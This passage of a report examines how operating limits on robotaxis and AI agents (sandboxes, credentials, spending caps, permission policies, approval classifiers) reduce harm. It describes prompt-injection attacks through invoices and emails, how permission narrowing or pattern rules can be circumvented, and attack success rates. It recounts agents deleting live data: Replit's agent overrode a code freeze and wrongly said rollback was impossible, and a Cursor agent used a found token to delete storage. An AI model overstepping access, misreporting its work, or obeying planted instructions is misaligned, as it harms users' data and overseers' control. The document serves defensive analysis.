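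Waymo's robotaxis drive much faster than the shuttles did and injure people much less often than typical drivers do. This rules out one strong claim for context caps, that an automated vehicle can have a low injury rate only if it is confined to walking or cycling speeds. The robotaxis' competence must explain a large part of their low injury rate.

But the cars still have a geofence, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) pointed out that they travel only on pre-mapped urban roads. Nobody has tested the same cars on unmapped roads. Their crash rate is evidence about *p* and *s*, the chance and severity of harm, inside the operating domain. It provides almost no evidence about either quantity outside that domain, so it does not show that the cars would be safe without limits.

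The order of the steps also matters. Stavanger ran its bus with a safety driver for years before getting permission to remove the driver, and Ruter drove in its area without passengers before carrying any. According to IIHS, Waymo opened to the public one city at a time, starting with Phoenix in 2020, followed by San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and a small service in Austin in 2024. Harm can be low in a wider domain if the software improves and evidence accumulates before each extension. These cases don't support removing the limits first and relying on the software to improve afterwards.

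Limits also give regulators a middle option between allowing everything and shutting a service down. California could bar Waymo from freeways, where its cars had shown a specific weakness, without treating city streets as equally dangerous.

Each extension also needs its own evidence. Waymo reports no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta over 8.6 million miles. Typical drivers would average 1.9 over that distance and have a 15% chance of none, so the clean record is encouraging but could easily be luck. Over the 21 million miles Waymo has driven in Austin, typical drivers would have about a 3% chance of none. Yet in the IIHS study, which ended in 2024, Waymo's overall crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than human drivers', on a small sample. No such comparison exists for freeways, because Waymo's human benchmark excludes them.

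## How are software agents limited by context?

A shuttle's mapped path holds its route, stops and speed caps in one set of instructions. By contrast, several separate programs control what a software agent can reach and do, and some of the limits change with the task. Most of these limits apply to a routine request such as "pay this invoice".

### Paying one invoice

Suppose a company receives an invoice for $1,840 from the firm that repairs its printers, and a clerk tells the accounts agent to pay it. The invoice is a PDF from outside the company, so it could be a forgery. It could also contain text aimed at the agent, such as an instruction to send the company's supplier list to a stranger. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

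The company first chooses which tools to offer the agent. The agent needs to read invoices, look up purchase orders and prepare payments. It doesn't need to edit supplier records, so the company can leave that tool out. Safin and Balta (2026) call this tool provisioning in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, a paper about regulated settings such as public offices. They also describe tool fencing, which keeps a tool available but narrows what it accepts. A fenced payment tool might reject any bank account that isn't already on file for the supplier. The tool makes this check itself, so it rejects a bad call regardless of why the model made it.

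Dividing the work among several agents can bypass these limits. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* gives the example of one agent that retrieves data, another that constructs a transaction and a third that submits it. Together they can make a payment that none could make alone, so the company has to check what the whole group can do.

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that restricts the files, networks and programs an agent can reach. The accounts agent might have access to the folder of incoming invoices but not the payroll, and be able to connect to the accounting system but not to the rest of the internet. If planted text leads it to try to send the supplier list to a stranger's server, the connection fails.

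A sandbox on a company's computer does little to limit a payment made on a bank's servers. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has an extra control for actions taken through outside services. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always asks for approval before calling a tool labelled as destructive. This works only if the tool's developer has labelled it correctly.

The agent also needs a credential, such as an access token, before the accounting system will accept its requests. The company could issue one that expires after an hour and works only for payments. Keeping the credential away from the agent would be safer still. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes this arrangement for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When the agent tries to upload code to the hosting site GitHub, the system attaches the token only after checking that the code is going to the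 configured branch. A payment service could check the payee in the same way before attaching the bank credential.

Spending and rate limits put a ceiling on the damage. If *c* is the largest single payment allowed, *r* the number of payments allowed per hour, *T* the life of the credential in hours and *B* the budget for the session, then

$$\text{largest possible loss} = \min(B,\; c\,r\,T)$$

With a $2,000 cap on each payment, five payments an hour and a one-hour credential, the agent can lose at most $10,000. A $3,000 session budget lowers the maximum to that amount. Without the budget, an eight-hour credential would raise it to $80,000. These limits don't depend on whether a payment is correct, so a $1,840 payment to a thief's account would pass all of them.

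Approval can catch a wrong payment that is within the spending limits. *Agent Reliability Profiles* sorts actions into twelve classes, mainly by how hard they are to undo. An internal note is reversible, a message to a customer is hard to take back, and a transfer of funds is irreversible. The company could therefore let the agent read and draft freely, and ask the clerk to approve only the payment. The approval screen should show the payee, account and amount, because the clerk can't check a payment if the screen shows only "Allow payment?"

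The proposal counts human approval as a safeguard only if the logs show that people review what they approve. Useful evidence includes how long they take and how often they edit or reject a payment. A company can also test whether the clerk catches a harmless but incorrect proposed payment, and block it before it takes effect. If the clerk approves everything by reflex, the proposal classifies the agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest.

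Finally, suppose the payment tool rejects the account number. The agent receives an error, ideally with a reason, and can look up the account on file, ask the clerk or stop. Stopping does little harm if the payment is still a draft. Safin and Balta call this write staging, where the agent creates a provisional record and a separate step makes it final. Stopping is riskier after the final step. If the connection fails just after the bank accepts the payment, an agent that tries again may pay twice. To stop safely, the agent must therefore find out what has already gone through.

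### Permissions that depend on the task

The $2,000 cap is a fixed permission, because it gives the same answer whatever the clerk asked for. A company could also make the payment tool available only when someone has requested a payment, or allow payment only to the supplier named in the purchase order that the agent has just looked up. If *c* is the proposed call to a tool, *u* the user's request and *h* what the agent has read and done so far, these permissions take the forms

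$$f(c), \qquad f(c,u), \qquad f(c,u,h)$$

In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) explain why fixed permissions are often a poor fit for a general-purpose agent. Sending email is legitimate when the user asks the agent to send Alice an update, but when the user asks for a summary of unread messages, the same tool could leak them to an attacker who planted an instruction in one. A fixed policy that permits every tool the agent might need is too broad to stop such an attack.

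Progent writes a policy for each task and updates it as the agent works. Its inputs are the user's request, the available tools and the result of each tool call. It then follows these steps:

1. A language model reads the request and writes an initial policy, a list of rules about which tools the agent may call and with which arguments.
2. The agent proposes a call.
3. Ordinary software compares the call with the policy. If a rule allows it, the call runs. If a rule forbids it or no rule matches, the software blocks it and returns an error that explains why.
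4. The language model reads the result and proposes a new policy.
5. A solver determines whether the new policy would allow anything that the old one did not. If not, the new policy takes effect automatically. Otherwise it needs approval, and the old policy stays in force unless the approver agrees.
6. The cycle repeats until the agent finishes the task or reaches a limit on the number of steps.

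The output at each step is a decision to run or block one call, plus the policy for the next step.

The fifth step uses an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. For an old policy *P* and a new policy *P′*, it has to establish whether

$$\exists\, c:\; c \in P' \ \text{ and }\ c \notin P$$

that is, whether some call exists that the new policy allows and the old one doesn't. An update that removes one permission and adds another must also go to the approver, or the agent could gradually exchange harmless permissions for dangerous ones.

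In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first the policy only allows the agent to search for that email. The task in it is to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes adding the tools for reading email and posting to Slack. This expands the policy, so it needs approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy narrows automatically to allow posts to that name only. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. Even if this leads the model to propose permission to send email, the solver detects an expansion and the approver can refuse.

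In tests on AgentDojo, a collection of agent tasks with planted attacks, only 6% of policy updates needed approval. But approving them is still difficult, because legitimate and malicious policy expansions can both originate in an email. The approver can also be a program that accepts every expansion, in which case the guarantee offers very little protection.

Automatic narrowing can help an attacker when the initial policy is too broad. Suppose the policy lets the agent pay any account up to $2,000. The agent reads a forged invoice, and the model narrows the policy to the account number printed on it. The solver correctly finds that the new policy allows nothing extra, so the change takes effect without approval, and the agent can now pay only the thief's account. If the initial policy had allowed only accounts already on file, adding the thief's account would have been an expansion and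 would have needed approval.

Other systems check more closely where a tool call's arguments came from. In *DRIFT* (2025), a model lists the smallest sequence of tool calls the task requires before the work begins. The model also writes a checklist for each call's arguments, including which earlier calls they depend on. For the printer invoice, such a checklist could require the account number to come from the supplier record.

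*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system that labels data as trusted or untrusted and raises an alert when untrusted data reaches a tool call. By default it treats everything that tools return as untrusted. An accounts agent gets nearly all its payment details from tools, so the clerk might see an alert for every invoice and soon stop reading the alerts. The company would have to decide which records to trust, such as its own supplier file.

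*ActGov* (2026) bases its rules on both the task and the source of each argument. A language model drafts the policy, but every rule must compile into a check that always gives the same answer for the same facts. The rules can permit a type of action but reject a particular argument. For example, they could allow payments but block one whose account number came from the invoice. The model is also instructed not to simply list approved tasks, so that the rules work for tasks it has not seen.

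### Rules outside the model

A company could instead write "never pay an account that isn't on file" in the agent's instructions. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tests a more general instruction to prefer tools with few privileges and to retry at the same privilege level before using a more powerful tool. It also proposes training models to use more powerful tools only as a last resort. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) trains a model by penalizing it for using more authority than a task needs.

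Instructions and training can reduce how often an agent tries something it shouldn't, but they leave the decision with the model. Anthropic explains in its Claude Code documentation that instructions affect what the model tries to do, while the program around the model enforces the permission rules.

The difference becomes more important as an agent does more work. If an agent breaks an instruction with probability *ε* on each of *n* independent occasions, the chance of at least one violation is

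$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

An agent that follows an instruction 99.9% of the time has a 63% chance of breaking it at least once in 1,000 occasions. An attacker can greatly increase that chance by searching for wording that makes the agent break the instruction. The model reads the company's rule and the attacker's text together, so one sentence in an invoice could defeat the rule just when it is needed. A payment tool that compares account numbers doesn't process that sentence as an instruction.

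Outside rules have weaknesses too. Many match the wording of a command, and there may be other ways to get the same result. Anthropic acknowledges that in Claude Code's Code Mode, where the agent writes code that calls its tools, the agent can run commands in forms that a user's rules don't match. A sandbox is harder to get around in this way because it restricts what a command can reach, however the agent writes it.

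Simple rules also have trouble with facts that aren't in any database. A rule can check that the account belongs to the printer firm, but not whether anyone repaired the printers. A person or a second model might flag the invoice as suspicious, although both can also be fooled.

### Scales of autonomy and agency

The clerk's part in the payment and the agent's powers are separate choices. Feng and colleagues' five-level scale of user roles, described earlier, covers the clerk's part. They also propose that an independent body certify an agent's level, so that other developers know how it will behave. Safin and Balta keep that scale and add a second one for agency, meaning what an agent can perceive and affect.

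The table applies both scales to the invoice. A deployment can combine any level of autonomy with any level of agency, so the two entries in a row don't have to occur together.

| Level | Autonomy: what the clerk does | Agency: the most the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator: gives a command for each step | Summarise text that the clerk supplies |
| 2 | Collaborator: shares the work and edits the agent's drafts | Check the arithmetic with local tools |
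| 3 | Consultant: confirms the agent's plan | Look up the purchase order, without changing it |
| 4 | Approver: signs off before the payment | Create a draft payment that someone can still change |
| 5 | Observer: watches and can intervene | Make the payment |

Reversibility belongs to the agency scale. A clerk's approval lowers the chance of a mistaken transfer but doesn't make the transfer easier to recover. A draft stage makes mistakes easier to correct, so a company may want both approval and a draft stage.

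Safin and Balta accept that autonomy and agency are separate choices but argue that the two constrain each other in practice. The more autonomy an agent has, the fewer chances people have to correct its errors, so it can work reliably only if its agency is low enough for the model to handle alone. They consider it workable to have a powerful agent that acts only on a person's command, or an agent that monitors new legislation all day but can't alter any official record. They are much less confident about an agent that files contracts by itself.

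Safin and Balta's argument is plausible, but it is a qualitative sketch without measurements. One of their examples shows why measurements would help. A public-sector organisation used an agent to sort incoming documents and email each one to the right department. At first, an expert confirmed every dispatch. As the classifier improved, the organisation removed that step and sent experts only the cases in which the classifier had low confidence. A document that the classifier misread with high confidence would now go out without review. The designers accepted this risk partly because the recipients might notice the mistake. Safin and Balta give no error rates for either arrangement.

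### An operating domain for financial agents

*Agent Reliability Profiles*, a working draft from September 2026, makes the operating domain one of five terms in the permitted scope of a deployed agent *D*:

$$S(D) = (T,\; O,\; A^{+},\; A^{-},\; C)$$

Here *T* is the level of autonomy, *O* is the operating domain, *A*⁺ and *A*⁻ are the permitted and prohibited actions, and *C* is the set of controls around the agent. *C* includes most of the invoice agent's limits, such as expiring credentials, spending caps and a sandbox.

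The autonomy levels run from T0 to T4. At T0 the agent only reads or suggests, and at T1 a person starts each action. At T2 the agent carries out several steps, but a person approves every material one. At T3 it handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain. At T4 it acts without approval inside fixed limits enforced by software, and the system must reach a tested safe state by itself. As in SAE's scale for vehicles, much depends on who takes over when the automation can't continue. According to the draft, a well-designed T4 agent may be safer than a T3 agent whose human backup has stopped paying attention.

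For a bank, the operating domain covers the use case, the data, the customers, the jurisdiction and the cost of failure. In one of the draft's examples, an agent handles payment exceptions (payments that need correction). It works at T2 and may read, analyse, draft and write internal notes. It may not move funds or contact outsiders, and the control software blocks and logs any attempt to do either. Such an agent could prepare the printer invoice but not pay it. If the vendor releases a new version of the model, the bank suspends the agent's assurance profile until it has retested the agent.

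An agent's profile specifies whether it should refuse, halt or escalate outside its domain. For example, a market-research agent should refuse to act on a margin call, a broker's demand for more collateral. Halting would suit an agent that discovers halfway through a task that its data is out of date. Escalating would make more sense if someone has to act soon, such as on a suspicious transfer.

Software can easily detect a prohibited action, but often has more difficulty detecting that a case is outside its domain. The draft describes an agent that reviews alerts about possible money laundering. Its domain includes structuring, which means splitting up transactions to avoid reporting rules, but excludes laundering through trade. The agent may use the same tools and customer records for both, so whether a case has crossed the boundary depends on what the records mean, which the agent may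 misjudge. Like the shuttles, it can miss a real exit from its domain or stop when it is still inside.

To test for this, the draft would give agents cases near and beyond the boundary and require a minimum score for recognising them. It has not yet shown that the tests predict what happens in real banks, and lists this as a question for future research.

### Default limits in two coding agents

The default settings of Claude Code and Codex, two leading coding agents, show two ways to combine these limits in late 2026. Anthropic's documentation describes auto mode, the usual starting mode for Claude Code in a terminal or VS Code. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese version of its Codex permissions page, recommends "Ask for approval" mode for most tasks.

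| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews an action that needs approval | Usually a second AI model | The user |
| Editing files in the project folder | No review, except for protected files | No review, except for protected files |
| Reading files elsewhere on the computer | Asks the user the first time | No review |
| Commands that use the network | The second model reviews them | The user must approve them |

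Codex's default limits rely mainly on a sandbox enforced by the operating system. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) reports that in August the sandbox still let Codex read files anywhere, but it blocked network access and allowed writing only in the project and temporary folders. Recent versions block a file request if the sandbox can't determine whether it is permitted.

Some of the Codex limits depend on context. OpenAI recommends letting Codex edit folders that are under version control but only read those that aren't, presumably because version control makes mistakes easier to undo. The cloud version makes passwords and other secrets available while Codex sets up its environment, then removes them before the agent starts work. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a newer beta feature that lets users define a named set of file and network rules for a particular kind of job. For example,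 a user could make a project editable but hide the files that hold its passwords.

Codex users can also hand approvals to an automatic reviewer. It reviews only requests that already need approval, so switching it on doesn't enlarge the sandbox. If the reviewer fails or times out, the action doesn't run.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, checks most actions other than reading files and editing the project. By default it blocks downloading and running unknown code, releasing software to customers, and irreversibly deleting files that existed before the session. Its decisions depend heavily on what has already happened. For example, the agent may delete jobs it created earlier in the session, but it needs clearer authority to remove something it didn't create. When the sandbox is on, the agent lists the internet addresses a command needs, and approval allows access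 to them for that command only.

Anthropic keeps the results of tool calls out of the classifier's requests, so text planted in a web page can't influence the classifier directly. The classifier does see the user's messages. Telling the agent that it "can force-push", which means overwriting a project's shared history, doesn't authorise the action unless the user also names the branch. Telling the agent "don't push" blocks the action, but the classifier rereads the conversation at each check, so the block can be lost if the software condenses a long session and drops that message. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a rule that denies the action.

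When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If nobody is there to answer, the action doesn't run and the agent continues its other work. Automated runs start by default in a stricter mode that denies any action needing approval unless the user has allowed it in advance.

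Users can remove most of these limits. Claude Code has a mode that skips nearly all permission checks, and Codex has one with no sandbox and no approvals. Companies can prevent their staff from removing the limits. For example, the settings OpenAI has published for its own use of Codex require a sandbox. Its network policy allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

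## Have these limits reduced harm from software agents?

In controlled tests, limits enforced outside the model stop most planted attacks, though they sometimes cause agents to complete far fewer tasks. Evidence from everyday use is weaker. Developers publish figures on how people handle permission requests, and a few companies have described how an agent deleted their data, but very little of this shows how often harm occurs.

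### Permission systems on benchmarks

Some of the clearest results come from Progent, which writes a policy for each task and checks every tool call against it. Shi and colleagues ran agents with and without Progent on AgentDojo, the collection of tasks with planted attacks. Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agents finished about as many tasks as they did without it. On a second collection, Agent Security Bench, it cut the share from 70.3% to 3.9%, again with little drop in the number of tasks finished.

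They also tested a simpler filter that allows or blocks whole tools, regardless of the arguments. It stopped fewer attacks than Progent and let the agent finish fewer tasks. For example, an accounts agent may need the payment tool to pay a legitimate invoice, but a filter that allows the tool also allows payments to a thief's account, and blocking the tool would prevent both.

Other designs give up much more usefulness for safety. *SPA* (2026) tests a system that plans a task in advance and can add information-flow control, which tracks where data came from and restricts where it may go. With planning alone, 4 of 949 AgentDojo attacks succeeded, all during the same banking task. None succeeded when flow control was added, but the share of tasks the agent finished fell from 53% to 29%. This was largely because the system rejected plans that passed untrusted output from one tool to a more sensitive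 one, as happens when an agent reads an invoice and then pays it.

Whether the extra control is worthwhile depends on how much an attack can cost. Suppose a share *a* of tasks contains an attack, a finished task is worth *V*, and a successful attack costs *L*. Flow control lowers the share of finished tasks by 0.24 and the share of successful attacks by 0.0042, so it pays when

$$0.0042\,a\,L > 0.24\,V \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{L}{V} > \frac{57}{a}$$

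Assuming one task in 1,000 contains an attack, flow control would be worthwhile for the accounts agent with a $3,000 session budget only if a finished task were worth less than about five cents. This is because the spending limit already prevents most of the losses that flow control could prevent.

This result depends on attackers behaving as they do in the benchmark. If they learned which task had the gap and attacked only that task, far more than 0.4% of attacks might succeed. In the worst case, where every attack succeeds without flow control and none succeeds with it, the break-even value of a task rises from five cents to $12.50.

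### The limit or the model?

A low rate of successful attacks may come from a good limit or from a model that ignores planted instructions. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) let the model decide how to use its privileges and ran 500 attacks on each of four models in two kinds of agent. On average, 91% of attacks succeeded against agents that decided one step at a time, and 79% against agents that planned first. The more capable models tended to be more vulnerable, which the paper attributes to their skill at following complex instructions.

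Newer models did far better on a different set of attacks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, which ran 72 scenarios ten times on each of three Claude models. With permission checks switched off, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, which matches two successes in 2,160 attempts. With auto mode on, none succeeded. That difference could easily be chance, so the test mainly shows that these models resisted the attacks without help, and it gives little evidence about whether auto mode protected them.

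The same test gives better evidence for limits on Codex. When Codex ran GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, 19% of the attacks succeeded. With the same model and Codex's automatic reviewer on, 5.8% succeeded, a reduction of about 69%. Anthropic, which sells a competing product, paid for the comparison, and OpenAI had released a new version of the reviewer by the time the results came out.

| Limit | Test | Attacks that succeeded without it | Attacks that succeeded with it | Finished tasks |
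|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% | About the same |
| Progent | Agent Security Bench | 70.3% | 3.9% | About the same |
| SPA's flow control, added to planning | AgentDojo | 0.4% | 0% | Down from 53% to 29% |
| Codex's automatic reviewer | Trajectory Labs | 19.0% | 5.8% | Not reported |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Trajectory Labs | 0.09% | 0% | Not reported |

The rows are not a ranking, because the models and attacks differ. Only the change within a row says anything about a limit.

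*Bounded Agents* (2026) separates the effect of the limit from that of the model more clearly. It inserts the attacker's tool call straight after the agent's first legitimate one, as if the attacker already controlled the model, so only the permission system or the situation itself can stop the call. Some of these attacks fail even with no defence, for example because the agent has not yet loaded the data the attacker wants. The paper traces four cases to a policy that lacked a rule for a particular pair of actions, which shows that an outside limit can fail when its written rules are incomplete.

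*Conflux* (2026) points out that a run can also look safe, with no violations recorded, because the agent never tried to change anything. In the AgentDojo runs available for that paper, the agent only read data, so the runs couldn't test whether a limit would stop a harmful write.

### Attackers who adapt

None of the results in the table come from attacks tuned to the limit being tested. AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench predate Progent. Trajectory Labs' attackers optimised their prompts against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, then used them unchanged on the newer ones.

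Real attackers can study a defence and try again. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites work in which adaptive attackers beat most of the twelve defences tested over 90% of the time, though these were mainly filters and model-side guardrails, not limits on access.

Attackers succeed much more often when they can keep trying. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that, on another benchmark, attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 succeed about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 5–6% of the time with 100 adaptive attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance, at least one of 100 would succeed 9.5% of the time. The actual rate is lower, so repeated attempts probably never work in some scenarios. Even so, an attacker who can send 100 invoices is at least 50 times as likely to succeed as one who sends a single invoice.

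*Sapien* (2026) uses a stricter test for a permission system whose rules depend on what the agent has done so far. The test covers all 97 AgentDojo tasks and 949 attacks on four models. An attack counts as successful if the policy would allow the benchmark's own attack sequence, or if a second AI agent, shown the policy and the attacker's goal, can find any other sequence that the policy allows. The second condition can expose gaps that the benchmark's designers didn't anticipate.

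Developers can also repair a limit and test it on attacks they haven't seen. Anthropic did this for auto mode with the safety company Apollo Research, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it on a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo did not design the unseen attacks to beat the new version.

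### What happens when people approve actions

User approval is supposed to catch wrong actions that a policy lets through. Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests according to an earlier Anthropic figure, and 97% according to the company's August 2026 account.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because a careful user would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Anthropic notes that users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, so they do object when there is something to discuss. But users may reject a plan as a matter of taste, while a command to list files rarely gives them a reason to object.

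The company's experiment is better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

The testers caught a share *c* = 0.136 of the errors, the same measure used earlier for a shuttle's attendant, and let 86% through, compared with 11% for the classifier. The testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed, so using both would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

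The testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed the same.

These testers had no code of their own to lose, and they might have been more careful on a live system. The experiment also used clearly dangerous commands, which should be easier for a classifier to catch. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 risky actions from real sessions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it.

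That classifier involves the same tradeoff between missed dangers and needless stops as a shuttle's check of its distance from its path. Its first stage, a quick filter, missed 6.6% of risky actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. A second, slower stage reviewed the actions the filter had flagged, which cut needless blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic accepted more missed dangers because an agent that stopped at one ordinary action in twelve would soon lead people to switch the checks off again.

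### Does approval become automatic with experience?

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often while it works. As they gain experience, users seem to move from checking each step to watching for signs of trouble.

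Attendants in Fairfax stepped in more often as they gained experience, braking gently before the shuttle could brake hard. But an attendant can see a hazard such as a double-parked van, while someone watching a software agent may see only a stream of commands. Some harmful commands also finish before anyone can react.

Reviewers of finished code show a similar drift. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between their earlier and later reviews, the share they approved rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share in which they asked for changes halved, from 11.2% to 5.6%. The agents' code may have improved over the same period, in which case some of the extra approvals were deserved. The study compared the rise across agents to check this, but that can't rule out an improvement that all of them shared.

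In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described approving familiar requests without much thought and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. The paper warns tool makers against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference. A user who repeatedly clicks "allow" may just have been in a hurry.

The requests can also be flawed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had chosen to approve everything automatically, and in 31, the request didn't show what the command would do to the files. A few reports fell into both groups. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

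Many users have also turned off some or all permission requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a standing rule that allows some commands without asking. For most of them, the rule is very broad. About 5% of users allow any command, and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which has nearly the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

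Nearly half of these users therefore have a much looser limit than the permission screen suggests. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules, so turning it on can tighten the limits for users who expected only fewer interruptions.

### Fewer requests from a sandbox

A sandbox can reduce the number of decisions people have to make. Anthropic reports that permission requests fell by 84% when it let Claude Code work freely inside one, with network access blocked by default.

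The experiment with paid testers suggests that people are more attentive during their first 16 requests than by their hundredth. But even the attentive testers refused only about one dangerous command in six. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the sandbox limiting what the agent can reach. The 84% figure doesn't measure that protection, because it counts interruptions rather than harm.

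Still, a sandbox is a rare case of a tighter limit that inconveniences the user less. On the shuttles, a stricter boundary check caused more needless stops, which gave attendants more reason to take the controls. A sandbox lets the agent do ordinary work without asking for permission, so users have less reason to switch the checks off. The benefit shrinks when the job needs the network or files outside the sandbox, because the agent then has to ask again.

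### Three deletions of live data

Since 2025, several organisations have described how an agent destroyed data they were using. Their accounts are often detailed enough to show which limit failed.

The first case happened in July 2025 at SaaStr, a community for software founders. Its founder, Jason Lemkin, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a coding platform. The agent had direct access to the live database during development. After some queries came back empty, it ran destructive commands on live business data. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and repeated it in eleven warnings in capital letters, but these were only instructions to the model, and nothing outside the model enforced the freeze.

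Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data by hand, even though the agent had said that a rollback would not work. Replit then added two limits that are enforced outside the model. It began automatically separating development databases from live ones, and it added a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

In February 2026, Alexey Grigorev lost the database behind DataTalks.Club, which runs free courses on data engineering and machine learning. He described the loss in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* He was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud services and keeps a record of the ones it manages. The agent had suggested keeping his new project separate from the old one, but Grigorev told it to share resources to save money.

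Grigorev had switched off permission checks. Because he was on a new laptop, Terraform had no record of the existing services and began creating copies of them. He stopped it and asked the agent to remove only the copies. Meanwhile, he transferred the record from his old computer, and the agent unpacked it into the working folder. The agent then proposed deleting everything in the record at once, and Grigorev agreed, not realising that the record now listed the live system.

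This was a boundary failure in the sense used for the shuttles. The agent and its user were wrong about which side of the boundary they were on, because the map had changed without their noticing. An approval request would probably not have helped, since Grigorev saw the proposal and thought it sensible. A separate account for the live system would have prevented the deletion.

The deletion also removed the database's automatic backups. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had kept a hidden copy and restored it in about 24 hours. Grigorev has since added deletion protection, a separate Terraform project and nightly backups that don't depend on the database. He decided against a second cloud account because he thought it was too much trouble for one person.

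The third deletion happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. An agent in Cursor, a code editor, found an access token on the user's computer and used it to delete a storage volume at the hosting company, Railway. According to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, the whole incident took nine seconds. PocketOS's founder said the company had created the token for routine work on web domains and had not known that it could delete live data.

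Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Narrower tokens were available, but the website didn't make the choice obvious. Someone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, while a program that used the direct interface deleted it immediately. Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to the direct interface.

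| Case | Missing limit | Limit that was too wide | Limit that someone or something overrode |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaaStr, July 2025 | Separate development and live databases | The agent's database access | A code freeze, given only as an instruction |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Separate live system; independent backups | One Terraform record for everything | Permission checks, which the user had switched off |
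| PocketOS, April 2026 | Delay on deletions made by programs | The access token | – |

A broad permission contributed to all three deletions, and none involved an attacker. Benchmarks built around planted instructions therefore miss a common way for agents to do damage, which is to take a bad step towards something the user wants. All three organisations got their data back, so the harm was mostly lost time. In the last two cases, recovery depended more on the hosting company than on any precaution the user had taken.

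A company's explanation of an outage can depend on whom it wants to blame. In December 2025, an AWS service that customers use to track their costs went down in one region. *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes. Amazon blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and said the same thing could have happened with any tool. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported that the agent had the same permissions as its operator and that the change needed no second approval.

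The two sides disagree about how much the agent was to blame but agree that access was too broad. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to live systems, which would be sensible whether an agent or an engineer makes the next mistake.

### How often does this happen?

Three detailed accounts aren't enough to calculate a rate of harm. Three deletions would be a rate of about one in 3,300 among 10,000 agents with access to live data, but one in 3.3 million among ten million such agents. The accounts don't include how many agents had similar access and did no damage, or how many had tighter limits and still caused harm.

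Public trackers don't fill the gap. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424* covers the DataTalks.Club deletion using Grigorev's blog post and one news article. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) records the same event with an AI-generated summary. Both trackers are useful for finding cases, but they depend on someone choosing to publicize an embarrassing mistake. Neither is a substitute for NHTSA's crash reports, which companies must file whether or not a journalist notices the crash. Even those reports omit the distance driven, so a reporting requirement for agent incidents would also need to cover the number of tasks or actions.

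Developers already hold much of this information. In May and June 2026, Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. An AI model graded the harm in each session. It found a serious action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

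This is the closest thing to a comparison of harm under different limits, but both figures are shares of flagged sessions. If auto mode sessions were flagged more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones, auto mode would have the higher rate of serious harm across all sessions. Users also chose their own mode and may have chosen differently for risky work.

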